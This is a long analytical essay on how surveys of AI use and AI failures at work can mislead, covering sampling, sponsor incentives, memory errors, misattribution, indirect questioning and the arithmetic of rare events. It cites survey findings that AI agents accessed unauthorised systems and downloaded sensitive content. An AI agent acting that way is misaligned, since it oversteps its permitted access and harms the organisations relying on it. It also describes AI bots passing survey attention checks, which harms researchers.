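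The remaining differences have to do with who answers and what they count as use. Allen reports that a November 2025 survey of senior executives at US firms by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put AI use at 78%, weighted by employment. The Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure for nearly the same months was 32%. Executives may know about AI projects that other respondents have missed. They may also count trivial uses, or feel pressure to report AI use because investors and boards expect it. Allen thinks that differences in samples and units explain most of the variation between such surveys. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and the executives' 78%, so the other explanations probably deserve more emphasis than he gives them.

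| Survey | What differs from the row above | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2025 | Starting point: AI "in producing goods or services" | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, from November 2025 | AI in any business function | About 17% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Senior executives answer, with different questions | 78% |
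| McKinsey, mid-2025 | Employees at all levels, many countries, not weighted by employment | 88% |

The change in the Census wording accounts for about seven of the 78 points between the top and bottom rows, and firm size accounts for about 15. Nobody can divide the other 56 neatly by cause, because the respondents, the questions and the countries all change together. The estimates also depend on which change is counted first, since a broader question might add more points among large firms than among small ones.

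Payment records suggest that results depend on which businesses are sampled, even without a survey. Ramp, a US company that handles business spending, tracks the share of firms in its data that pay for AI products. Benaich puts that share at 55.9% for September 2026, more than twice the Census rate, even though Ramp excludes firms that use only free tools. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average American business.

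The choice of sample also affects surveys of AI failures. If half of all companies that use AI have had an incident, a sample like McKinsey's would show incidents at 44% of organisations and a sample like the Census Bureau's at about 12%, even though the AI systems were equally reliable in both.

Trends over time need the same care. McKinsey's chart shows AI use rising from 20% in 2017 to 88% in 2025, but the company changed its definition of AI use during that period. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Census Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison hopes the note will prevent confusion, but the figures from before and after that date may not be strictly comparable.

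### Careless, bogus and machine-written answers

Some people on opt-in panels rush through surveys to collect the reward without reading the questions. Pew calls them bogus respondents and finds that they tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve". This is a particular problem for surveys of AI failures, which mostly ask whether somebody has seen or suffered something, because a careless "yes" looks the same as a real report of harm.

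*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew, 2024) describes an experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is practically zero. It also discusses an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its own probability panel, 3% of that age group agreed. A figure of one in five can therefore come largely from people who weren't paying attention, at least when the true share is very small and the respondents are young.

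AI could make this worse by filling in surveys automatically. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent for *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), a paper in the journal PNAS. The AI passed 99.8% of attention checks, the trick questions pollsters use to catch careless people. This showed that such fraud is possible and hard to spot, but not that it is common.

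Opt-in panels give people a financial incentive to answer surveys with AI. Pew Research Center calculates that a person running five AI accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could make $30,000 a month on these panels. The same person could earn about $22 a month from Pew's panel, where each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month. Pew runs a probability panel, so it has an interest in this comparison, but its point about scale doesn't depend on the exact sums.

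The one broad attempt so far to measure AI-generated survey responses found few of them. Andrew Gordon and other researchers affiliated with Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, examined about 4,800 responses from 12 survey platforms. Their tool flagged fewer than 1% as likely to come from AI chatbots, according to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), a weekly digest for statisticians. The exception was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where the tool flagged about 16%. Gordon thought those answers looked more like they came from older scripted bots than from chatbots.

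Prolific sells access to human respondents and developed the detection tool, so it benefits from favorable findings about both. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had. A trial of that size can't rule out that the tool wrongly flags up to about 2% of human answers, so all of the flagged responses outside Mechanical Turk might be false alarms. The tool could also miss AI respondents that a fraudster has disguised in ways the trial didn't include. The study dates from April 2026, and newer AI systems may be harder to detect. Gordon and his colleagues concluded that careless and dishonest humans remain the bigger threat.

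### What the sponsors sell

SailPoint sells access-control software, and companies have more need for it if AI agents often access the wrong systems. In its press release, SailPoint gives the figures on unintended actions, then states that "comprehensive identity security solutions" are essential and lists the features they must have.

BSI writes standards and also earns money by certifying companies. It published a standard for managing AI in late 2023 and now certifies businesses against it. BSI therefore offers the obvious remedy when its surveys find that companies lack rules and safeguards for AI.

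TRADESAFE's interest is less direct. It sells lockout devices, safety signs and eyewash stations, none of which would stop an AI system from leaving a step out of a procedure. The company may mainly want attention. It asks anyone who shares the findings of its survey of 503 workers to link back to its website, and such links can help a shop appear higher in search results. An alarming result serves that purpose better than a dull one, whatever its subject.

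GoTo could benefit from both good and bad news about AI. Its communications and IT support products include AI features, so it gains if employers think AI is worth having. It also gains if IT departments worry about losing control of AI and buy better tools to manage it. Paligo, which sells software for managing technical documents, also benefits when companies want AI but blame its errors on outdated or badly organised documents.

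Companies that sell AI usually prefer low failure figures. VelocityEHS, a safety software firm in the same trade as TRADESAFE, surveyed 1,008 safety professionals in March 2026 and found that 70% trust AI-generated insights to inform their decisions, according to The Safety Mag's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption* (2026). Six months later, TRADESAFE found that 63% of workers would trust a safety policy less if they knew AI had partly written it, as Tilo reports. Each company published the finding that suited its business, but both results could be true, because VelocityEHS asked safety professionals about advice they can weigh, while TRADESAFE asked a broader group about rules they have to follow.

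A sponsor's products don't always predict its findings. Resume.org sells an AI-powered résumé builder but titled its press release *AI Slop Crisis*. The company may have cared more about publicity than about AI's reputation.

Organisations with nothing to sell can also have a stake in a survey's findings. Unions that want a say in how employers introduce AI can use evidence that it harms workers, and campaign groups can use evidence of danger to win supporters and donations. McKinsey sells companies advice on AI, and a report that nearly nine in ten organisations use AI may worry managers at the rest.

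### From question to headline

A sponsor can influence a survey by choosing its topic. BSI asked business leaders about governance programmes, codes of practice and risk assessments. Its press release gives many figures on such safeguards but none on how often AI output was wrong. A small company whose owner checks every AI draft might have few errors but no governance programme, and it would still count towards BSI's "governance gap".

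Wording also affects survey results. Changing a few words in a Census Bureau survey raised measured adoption by about 70%, even though the Bureau had no product to promote. A sponsor with a preferred answer has at least as much room to influence results through wording.

The answer options matter too. SailPoint's release gives examples of unintended actions by agents, such as accessing unauthorised systems (39%), downloading sensitive content (32%) and sharing inappropriate data. These are all access problems, and SailPoint sells software that controls access. Giving a customer the wrong refund would also be an unintended action, but the release includes no examples of that kind.

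A survey's sponsor decides which results to stress. In the headline of its 2025 release, BSI described firms as "sleepwalking" into an AI crisis. Yet the share of leaders who said formal processes controlled their AI use had risen from 15% to 47% in six months, and the share using voluntary codes of practice had risen from 19% to 34%. Other measures had got worse. For example, the share that included AI risks in their wider compliance work had fallen from 60% to 49%. BSI could have used the same poll to support a headline about firms improving. The changes are uncertain, because the February poll included India and the August one did not, and BSI doesn't explain in the release whether it adjusted for that.

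News coverage can then overstate a survey's findings. Occupational Health & Safety ran the TRADESAFE story as "Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures", but TRADESAFE asked workers whether they had personally seen a faulty document and did not inspect any documents itself. An accurate headline would have been "A third of workers say they have seen faulty AI safety documents". EHS Today called the errors "fairly common" based on the 36%, which is a share of workers, not documents. It also suggested that the lack of accountability policies partly explained the lack of review, but the reported percentages don't establish that causal link.

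Survey figures can also change meaning as writers repeat them. When McKinsey released its 2025 results, PPC Land correctly wrote in *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* (2025) that 88% "of respondents" reported regular AI use. By September 2026, this had become "88% of organisations" in Gibson's *Is your business prepared for when AI gets it wrong?* (2026), an article for the South African site IT-Online. The article presented the figure as McKinsey's latest, although the 2026 edition had come out a week earlier. Its main source, the head of a consultancy that specialises in management standards, warned that doing nothing could cost far more than adopting such standards.

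### How to check a sponsored survey

Sponsorship does not make a survey's results false. A company can ask fair questions about a problem its products address, and it may know better than a university what to ask because it works on that problem every day. Without sponsors, many of these questions would have no data. Several sponsors also hired outside researchers: SailPoint used Dimensional Research, BSI used the polling firm FocalData, and GoTo worked with Workplace Intelligence.

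An outside pollster makes invented or miscounted answers less likely, but the client may still choose the topic, approve the questions and write the press release. Publishing the whole questionnaire and the full results is a better safeguard, because outsiders can then see what respondents read and which findings the sponsor left out. Epoch AI published both for its survey with Ipsos. SailPoint's release gives the pollster, the number of respondents and the screening rule. It omits the survey dates, the exact questions and, most important for deciding whom the 80% describes, the source of the participants.

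The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main US professional body for pollsters, has long asked its members to disclose who paid for a survey, the exact wording and how they selected respondents. Its task force on AI proposed additions in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). These would require researchers to report which tasks they gave to AI, how people checked the work and how many of the respondents were human. Disclosure rules make a poor survey easier to recognise, but they don't stop a company from publishing one, and many firms that run surveys for publicity don't belong to the association.

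There is little direct evidence that sponsors change the results of AI surveys. A proper test would use the same questions and similar samples for two sponsors with opposite interests, and none of the surveys described so far did that. Comparing the TRADESAFE and VelocityEHS surveys can't replace such a test, because the companies' questions and respondents differed as well as their products.

Medicine has better data on the influence of funding. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed studies that compared drug and device research by source of funding. Industry-sponsored research reported favourable results on effectiveness about 27% more often than other research. The size of the effect may differ for polls. But medical studies usually follow stricter rules than press releases about surveys, so sponsors of AI polls have more freedom to shape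 what they publish.

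## What respondents notice, remember and blame on AI

Workers may overlook an AI failure, misremember it, blame it on the wrong cause or keep quiet about it, so their answers can be inaccurate even when a survey has a random sample and a neutral sponsor.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Surveys miss failures that nobody detected, which lowers the failure rates they report, especially when mistakes are hard to see. Anyone can spot a garbled table, but only someone who knows the machine is likely to notice a missing step in a lockout procedure, because the text still reads smoothly and the software usually gives no warning.

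Workers mostly report failures that were obvious at the time, because someone who accepts a plausible wrong answer thinks the AI worked. In a survey of 2,037 working US adults by WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, only 24.6% said AI works on the first try (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI*). Workers notice this kind of failure because they have to ask again.

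People discover some mistakes only after the survey. Suppose an AI assistant puts an outdated tax rate into an invoice in November, and an accountant discovers it in March. A survey in December misses the mistake. A survey the following December may miss it too, if respondents think of it as last year's error. New AI systems can look more reliable than old ones simply because people have had less time to find their mistakes.

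Careful checking makes survey results look worse. If a company hires a second reviewer who catches twice as many mistakes, more of its staff will say they have seen AI errors, even though fewer faulty documents reach customers.

What people notice also depends on their job. In the TRADESAFE poll, company leaders were far more likely than safety professionals to report independent review of AI-drafted documents, and the poll can't show which group is right. Herbert Post, a vice president of TRADESAFE, told Tilo that leaders may believe in a check that workers don't see. Leaders may know the official policy while safety professionals know who actually reads the drafts. But the leaders could be right if, for example, an outside consultant reviews documents after the safety department has finished with them. Safety professionals may also be stricter about what counts as "independent".

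People miss more when they answer for others than when they answer for themselves. Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, describe a study that compared interviews with hospital records. Respondents left out 7% of their own hospital stays and 14% of other household members' stays. A manager reporting on a team's AI mistakes is in a similar position, and a wrong number in a colleague's spreadsheet is much easier to overlook than a relative's hospital stay.

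### Forgetting and misdating

Forgetting lowers the number of events people report, while telescoping raises it because people mistakenly place older events in the period the question covers. Neter and Waksberg (1964) tested how households reported spending on home repairs and alterations in a US Census Bureau experiment. When interviewers asked about three months instead of one, people reported substantially fewer small jobs but almost as many large ones. People also dated more spending too late than too early.

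People also reported far fewer jobs for the most recent month when the interview covered six months than when it covered that month alone. Their memories of the month were equally fresh, so the longer task seems to have made them less thorough. In *Six Ways to Improve Participant Recall*, the research firm MeasuringU puts the loss with six-month recall at 32%, presumably referring to this comparison.

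Another experiment checked households' answers against a department store chain's sales records. According to Sudman and Bradburn, households underreported their purchases of furniture and large appliances by 11% when the recall period was about three months, 41% at six months and 47% at nine. These figures are net of telescoping, which made up for some of the forgotten purchases.

Sudman and Bradburn combine the two errors in a simple formula:

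reported events ÷ actual events = share remembered × (1 + share added by telescoping)

In their example, people remember 90% of their milk purchases over two weeks, and telescoping adds 35%, so they report about 22% too many purchases (0.9 × 1.35 ≈ 1.22). Over a longer period, they forget more and telescoping adds a smaller share. If they remembered only half the purchases and telescoping added 10%, they would report 45% too few. A question about the past month, such as the one about workslop, is therefore more likely to produce an overcount than Resume.org's question about the past year.

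Most AI surveys ask whether something happened, not how many times. When failures are frequent, forgetting and telescoping hardly affect the answers, because nearly everyone has seen a recent failure and a worker who remembers only one of ten still correctly answers yes. Both matter more when failures are rare, because a worker may forget the only recent one and wrongly answer no, or misdate an older one as recent and wrongly answer yes. Telescoping is less of a problem where AI is new, since workers who got their first AI tool eight months ago have no AI errors from before the past year to misdate.

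People also remember serious events better than trivial ones. In US health surveys that Sudman and Bradburn reviewed, patients failed to report 10% of hospital stays but 36% of all visits to a doctor. Workers will probably remember an AI error that injured someone and forget one that took five minutes to fix. A survey can therefore miss most failures and make the typical failure look more severe than it was.

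### Marking the start of the period

Crime surveys deal with telescoping by interviewing people more than once. The US National Crime Victimization Survey interviews households seven times, six months apart. From the second interview on, respondents are asked about the period since the previous one. They can use that interview to help date a crime, and interviewers can check whether the crime was already reported then. Researchers call these interviews bounded.

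A first interview has no earlier interview to mark the start of the period it covers, and crime rates from first interviews are higher. The survey's statisticians left first interviews out of the estimates until 2006, when they began including them with a downward adjustment. Berzofsky, Moore and colleagues (2020) found in *Potential Survey Error Due to a Panel Design* that 31.5% of interviews in the second half of 2009 were unbounded, meaning they had no such marker. Fewer than half of these were a household's first interview. Most of the rest were with people who had moved into a sampled home or missed the previous round.

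Some respondents who are interviewed repeatedly may learn to answer no, because each crime they report leads to a long series of follow-up questions. Berzofsky and colleagues expect the true crime rate to lie between the rate from first interviews, which telescoping inflates, and the rate from second interviews, which fatigue may already have lowered.

Abate, de Brauw and colleagues (2022) tested bounding with a randomised experiment in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Some households received one visit and others two, with the first of the two visits marking the start of the period they reported on. Households visited once reported eating 16% more food on average than those visited twice (95% confidence interval about 7% to 26%). The effect for AI errors could be larger or smaller, since people eat every day but may see a serious AI error once a year.

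A pollster could bound an AI survey by interviewing the same workers in January and July and counting only failures since January. That costs more than a single poll, and some workers will have changed jobs by July. Cheaper aids reduce either forgetting or telescoping (remembering events as more recent than they were), but not both. Sudman and Bradburn found that looking up records, such as receipts, reduces telescoping but does little about forgotten events. Showing people a list of possible answers reduces forgetting but may increase telescoping. A questionnaire that lists near misses, injuries and failed inspections will remind workers of more incidents, but some may be from before the period.

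### Reported use and logged use

People are also bad at estimating how much they use technology. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that asked people how much they used phones and other digital media and also logged their use with software. Across 44 studies, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Reported use therefore accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

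Self-reports were not consistently too high or too low. In 49 comparisons of average use, the reported average was more than 5% too high in 23, more than 5% too low in 23 and within 5% of the logs in three. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by adding or subtracting a standard percentage. Logs have faults too, such as counting an app that runs in the background, but Parry and colleagues consider them more reliable than memory. Their results concern use, not AI errors, but they matter for anyone who estimates a failure rate by dividing the errors workers remember by the hours of AI use they remember.

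*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI. The researchers asked 504 people on the survey platform Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study there, and 11.3% said yes. They also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific members, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with the studies these members had completed. Of the 408, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help with a study at least once.

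The two percentages describe different groups, since only about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, about 43% of everyone surveyed would have used AI on a study, nearly four times the share who reported doing so.

Much of that gap may come from forgetting and misclassification rather than lying. The 408 members had used ChatGPT on just 1% of their submissions, often for a single exchange, and could easily forget doing so. The researchers also relied on an AI model to judge which chats had helped with a study. Members averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so even if the model wrongly flagged only one submission in 2,000, a member with that many would probably be wrongly flagged at least once. Sehgal and colleagues checked the model against human judgements of 100 submissions, which is too few to rule out such a small error rate.

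In Sierra Leone, by contrast, *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) found that teachers reported more chatbot use than the logs recorded, with 77.4% saying they consulted an AI chatbot for information about teaching. The teachers may have exaggerated, but 40% also said they had lent their phones to other teachers to use the chatbot, and the logs would have counted everyone sharing a phone as one user.

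### Blaming AI, or failing to

When workers misjudge what caused a mistake, a survey can overcount or undercount AI failures. GoTo's survey found that some employees blame AI for their own mistakes. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told Lichtenberg that people would focus on AI's mistakes even if it were wrong 1% of the time and humans 10%. His percentages were illustrative, and his company sells AI software. Still, if AI errors attract more attention than human ones, workers will remember and report them more often.

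In other cases, people don't realise that AI was involved. It may be built into an accounting program that looks the same as it did last year, or a colleague may have used it without saying so. More than half of employees in Germany use AI at work, mostly without their employer having introduced it, according to *Employees Use AI*, the research institute ZEW's summary of a study for the labour ministry. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that 45.7% of its 647 participants had used AI for a message to someone in the past two weeks. It also found that readers still form overly positive impressions of the senders, which suggests that they rarely consider that AI may have helped.

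Suppose a company finds 100 faulty documents, and AI introduced the fault in 40 of them. Staff correctly blame AI for 60% of the 40, which makes 24. They also wrongly blame it for 20% of the other 60, which makes 12. The total of 36 is close to the true 40, but a third of the reports are wrong. If AI had introduced only 10 of the 100 faults, then at the same rates staff would correctly blame AI for 6 and wrongly blame it for 18, so they would report 24 AI errors instead of 10. Managers who see AI in any poor work will therefore inflate the figures most where AI causes few of the mistakes.

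Even when respondents know that AI was involved, it may not have caused the harm. For example, a mechanic might injure a hand while servicing a machine whose AI-drafted lockout procedure lacks a step. An investigator would first check the document's history, because an employee may have deleted the step later. The investigator would also check what material the AI was given, since an outdated manual could explain the omission. Other questions are whether the mechanic followed the procedure and whether the missing step would have prevented the injury, which it might not have if the lock was broken.

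That evidence could establish that an AI error caused one injury, but not that using AI makes injuries more common, because people leave out steps too. To test whether it does, the investigator would need to compare injuries under AI-drafted and human-written procedures for similar jobs. TRADESAFE's respondents reported outcomes "linked to" an error, which could mean anything from a proven cause to a suspicion.

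Respondents may also confuse cause with responsibility. Tilo reports that 64% in the same poll agreed that blaming AI for a mistake usually means a company's oversight isn't clear enough. If a manager approves a faulty AI draft, someone who thinks this way may blame the manager and not report an AI failure, even though the AI's output was wrong.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Workers may notice an AI error, remember it and correctly attribute it to AI, but still not mention it. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, surveyed 2,400 executives and employees in the UK. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of employees had seen AI produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation, yet 90% of executives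 believed employees were comfortable raising concerns.

Such fear affects some surveys more than others. An employee who says nothing to a manager may still report a failure in an anonymous survey, so surveys of workers can reveal failures missing from the company's own records. A company survey will miss these failures if the executive who answers it never heard about them. Some employees won't trust the pollster either, especially if their employer sent them the link.

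Many workers also hide their AI use. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 57% of employees admitted doing so, according to OODA Loop's *Why Employees Aren’t Transparent About Their AI Usage*. They have some reason to, since people judged colleagues who disclosed AI use to be lazier and less competent in four Duke University experiments with more than 4,000 participants in total (Voss, 2026). The software company Atlassian reached a similar conclusion in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, after having 961 US knowledge workers evaluate the same email. When staff hide their AI use, their colleagues have to guess whether AI caused a mistake.

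Changes in what people admit are hard to interpret. Lichtenberg reports that in WalkMe's surveys, the share of respondents who said they had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Workers may have become more open about using AI, or so used to it that they no longer think of AI-written text as somebody else's work.

Researchers can look for concealment by asking people about others. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. The researchers think shame explains the gap. But as the US broadcaster KQED points out, students may also overestimate how much others use AI. One student who often talks about ChatGPT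 can influence many classmates' estimates.

Employees may exaggerate their AI use if their employer wants them to use it. The host of Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* raised this possibility, and Imas agreed that the context matters. If the same employees also hid the mistakes that resulted, AI would look more reliable than it is.

Comparisons with official records show how much people can conceal on other subjects. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that checked individual answers against the truth. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. People rarely confessed to bad behaviour they hadn't engaged in, but they often falsely claimed good behaviour, such as voting. Admitting to an AI error at work is probably less risky than admitting to tax evasion, so these figures show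 the likely direction of misreporting in AI surveys but not its size.

### Asking sensitive questions indirectly

In a list experiment, respondents can admit something without the pollster learning which of them did. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many workers have hidden an AI error from their manager. The pollster randomly divides 1,000 workers into two groups of 500. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I travelled for work last month", and the second sees the same three plus "I have hidden an AI error from my manager". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true.

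The first group's answers total 600, an average of 1.20 per person, and the second group's total 675, an average of 1.35. Because the lists were assigned at random, the pollster attributes the extra 75 to the added statement. About 75 of the 500 workers in the second group, or 15%, have therefore hidden an error, but the pollster doesn't know which ones.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because answers to the harmless statements also vary by chance. If 15% of the 1,000 workers had said yes to a direct question, the margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points. If each harmless statement is true of 40% of workers, independently of the others, the list experiment's margin is about 11 points, so the true figure could be anywhere between 4% and 26%. The pollster would need roughly 25,000 workers to reduce the margin to 2.2 points.

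Randomised response instead uses a coin toss to hide individual answers. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a yes reveals little about any one person. If 15% of workers have hidden an error, about 57.5% will say yes, made up of the 50% who toss heads and 15% of the other half. The pollster subtracts 50 from 57.5 and doubles the result to get 15%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about six points, which is smaller than the list experiment's but still nearly three times that of a direct question.

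List experiments and randomised response both depend on respondents following unusual instructions. *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that a list experiment works only if people count truthfully and the sensitive statement doesn't change their answers to the others. Someone for whom all four statements are true would reveal the secret by answering "four", so they may say "three" instead. With randomised response, a worker who has never hidden an error may refuse to say yes just because a coin landed heads. Bursztyn and colleagues found that both methods sometimes fail to make answers more accurate, because they confuse people or make the question seem more sensitive.

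Sehgal and colleagues included a list experiment in their Prolific survey, using a more efficient version in which each of 1,996 people answered two lists, one of which contained the statement about using AI. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2% (95% confidence interval 9.7% to 18.7%), and the direct question gave 11.3% (8.7% to 14.3%). The list experiment was less precise even with four times as many people as the direct question, and the difference between the estimates could be due to chance. Few people may have been hiding their AI use, or the lists may not have reassured those who were. The added privacy also couldn't help people report AI use they had forgotten.

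## From a share of respondents to frequency and severity

To turn a share of respondents into a failure rate, an analyst has to know or assume how many AI outputs each respondent saw. Few surveys collect this number, and different assumptions about it can change the result a hundredfold.

### From one sighting to a failure rate

Suppose each AI output has the same chance, p, of being wrong, regardless of the others. One output is then correct with probability 1 − p, and n outputs are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case, a person who looks at all n outputs and recognises every mistake will see at least one:

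share who see a failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In Resume.org's survey, 70% of managers had seen a direct report make an AI-related mistake in the past year, so 30% had seen none. If each output fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)^n, which we can set to 0.3 and solve for p. If each manager saw 100 outputs, the failure rate was about 1.2%, or one in 84. With 1,000 outputs it was 0.12%, and with 10,000 it was 0.012%, or one in 8,300. Resume.org did not publish the number of outputs, so the 70% figure is consistent with all three rates.

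The share of managers who see a mistake can also rise while the AI gets better. Suppose each manager saw 1,000 outputs this year and 70% of managers saw a mistake. If the failure rate halves next year but their teams use AI three times as much, that share would rise to 84%.

A longer reference period raises the share of respondents who report a failure, just as heavier use does. The Infosys Knowledge Institute, the research arm of an IT services company, surveyed 1,500 senior executives for *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, and 95% reported negative consequences of AI at their company in the past two years. If every company faced the same risk every month, regardless of what had happened before, the share would be 78% over one year and 12% over one month.

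Real failures often cluster. An assistant with an outdated price list will get every quote wrong until somebody replaces the list. If outputs come in batches of ten that are either all right or all wrong, the 70% implies a failure rate about ten times the simple estimate, because each manager who saw one mistake probably saw ten. Missed failures also raise the implied rate. If managers notice only a quarter of mistakes, p in the formula becomes p × 0.25, and the true rate is four times the simple estimate.

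| Outputs seen by each manager | Independent failures, all noticed | Independent failures, a quarter noticed | Failures in batches of ten, all noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 4.8% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.48% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.012% | 0.048% | 0.12% |

Resume.org's figures show that the simplest estimate is wrong. If all managers had seen the same number of outputs and failures had been independent, about 36% of managers would have seen exactly one mistake and 34% more than one. But 55% said they had seen mistakes several or many times. Some managers must therefore see far more mistakes than others, because their teams are larger, use AI more or use it badly. This uneven exposure also makes the simple estimate too low. In an extreme case, if 30% of managers led teams that never used AI and the rest each saw 50 mistakes a year, the survey would still show that 70% had seen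 mistakes. Of the errors here, only false reports make the estimate too high.

Asking how often failures happen is better than asking whether they ever do. In a survey by Paligo (2026), seven in ten respondents reported materially wrong AI answers or actions at least monthly. That is at least 12 a year for each of them, but calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of answers and actions, since 12 failures are 10% of 120 but 0.1% of 12,000.

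### One accident, ten witnesses

When ten colleagues see the same accident, a survey that reaches all ten gets ten reports of it. National polls rarely reach two people from the same workplace, so few of their respondents will describe the same event. The polls still overcount accidents, because an accident with ten witnesses has ten chances to enter the sample instead of one.

Suppose 100,000 workers have 100 serious accidents in a year. Ten workers see each accident, including the one it injures. If nobody sees two accidents, 1,000 workers (1%) can truthfully say they have seen one, but only 100 (0.1%) were injured. Someone who reads the 1% as an injury rate will overestimate that rate tenfold.

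TRADESAFE asked respondents what they had seen, and 3% reported a serious injury linked to a faulty AI document. Even if every report was accurate, the 3% could mean three injuries per 100 workers or 0.3, depending on whether one person or ten saw each injury.

Pollsters still have reasons to ask about sightings. A poll of 500 of these imaginary workers would reach about five witnesses, but would have a 60% chance of reaching nobody who had been injured. Asking "did it happen to you?" also misses anyone who died and probably many who are still off work. That question works better for injuries than for faulty documents, since hundreds of people may read a faulty procedure on a noticeboard without anyone being harmed.

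A pollster can keep the question about sightings and correct for the overlap by asking how many people saw each event. Each report then counts as one divided by that number. If three people in a sample of 1,000 report accidents with two, five and ten witnesses, the total is 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10, or 0.8 accidents per 1,000 workers instead of three. Witnesses have to guess how many others were there, but a rough guess is better than treating every report as a separate accident.

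### Why surveys overstate rare events

Some people who saw an event will fail to report it, and some who didn't see it will report it by mistake. Sensitivity is the share of true witnesses who say yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else who say yes. Together they determine the survey result:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

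Suppose 1% of workers have seen a serious injury caused by a faulty AI document and all of them report it, while 2% of the other workers wrongly report one. The survey will show about 3% (1% + 99% × 2%). In a sample of 514, that is about five true reports and ten false ones.

TRADESAFE's figure for serious injuries was also 3%, but nobody has measured the false-positive rate in its poll, so the example only illustrates what could happen. Very different realities would produce the same result:

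| True share | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Irrelevant | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 3% |
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 6% | 50% | 0% | 3% |

A false-positive rate of 2% is plausible for an online poll, given that 12% of young opt-in respondents told Pew they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. It has little effect when the event is common. If 36% of workers had truly seen a faulty document, as TRADESAFE's respondents reported, the same 2% would raise the result only to about 37%. The gravest outcomes are rarer, so a poll's figures for them are the least reliable.

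An analyst who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

When events are rare, estimating the true share requires knowing the false-positive rate precisely. If 3% of respondents report an event and sensitivity is perfect, a false-positive rate of 2% implies a true share of about 1%, while a rate of 2.5% implies about 0.5%, or half as much.

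The best-known dispute over this problem is about how often Americans use guns in self-defence. In the 1990s the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed 4,977 Americans, and 1.33% of them, about 66 people, reported doing so within a year. Scaled up to the whole country, that came to about 2.5 million uses. The estimate from the National Crime Victimization Survey was 108,000, according to *Defensive Gun Uses*, a later analysis of another national telephone survey.

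David Hemenway of Harvard argued in 1997 that false positives explained the difference. Harvard School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* summarises his argument, which draws on the epidemiology of rare diseases. When a condition is rare, even an accurate test produces more false positives than true ones. In one of his examples, only two people in a sample of about 5,000 have actually used a gun in self-defence. If 1.3% of the others wrongly say they have, that adds 64 people, and the survey total is 33 times the true number. Hemenway also compared the survey with outside figures and found that it implied more defensive gun uses during burglaries than the crime survey's total for all burglaries of occupied homes.

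Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, accepted Hemenway's arithmetic but not his assumptions. They argued that he had made up both the false-positive rate and the tiny number of true users, and that what matters is whether false positives outnumber false negatives. In their survey, a respondent had to give as many as 19 consistent answers to invent a gun use, but only had to say "no" to hide one. A supervisor also called back to check every reported case. Many true users had a motive to hide what they had done, because defensive gun use usually involves illegal possession. Kleck and Gertz also replied that the crime survey misses many crimes, so its burglary total can't serve as a ceiling.

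Kleck and Gertz also offered their own example, in which 96 of 5,000 people (1.92%) have used a gun in self-defence, half of them deny it, and ten others falsely claim it. They wrote that the survey would show 1.32%, but 48 true reports and ten false ones make 58 of 5,000, or 1.16%. The correct figure helps their case because it makes the survey's undercount larger.

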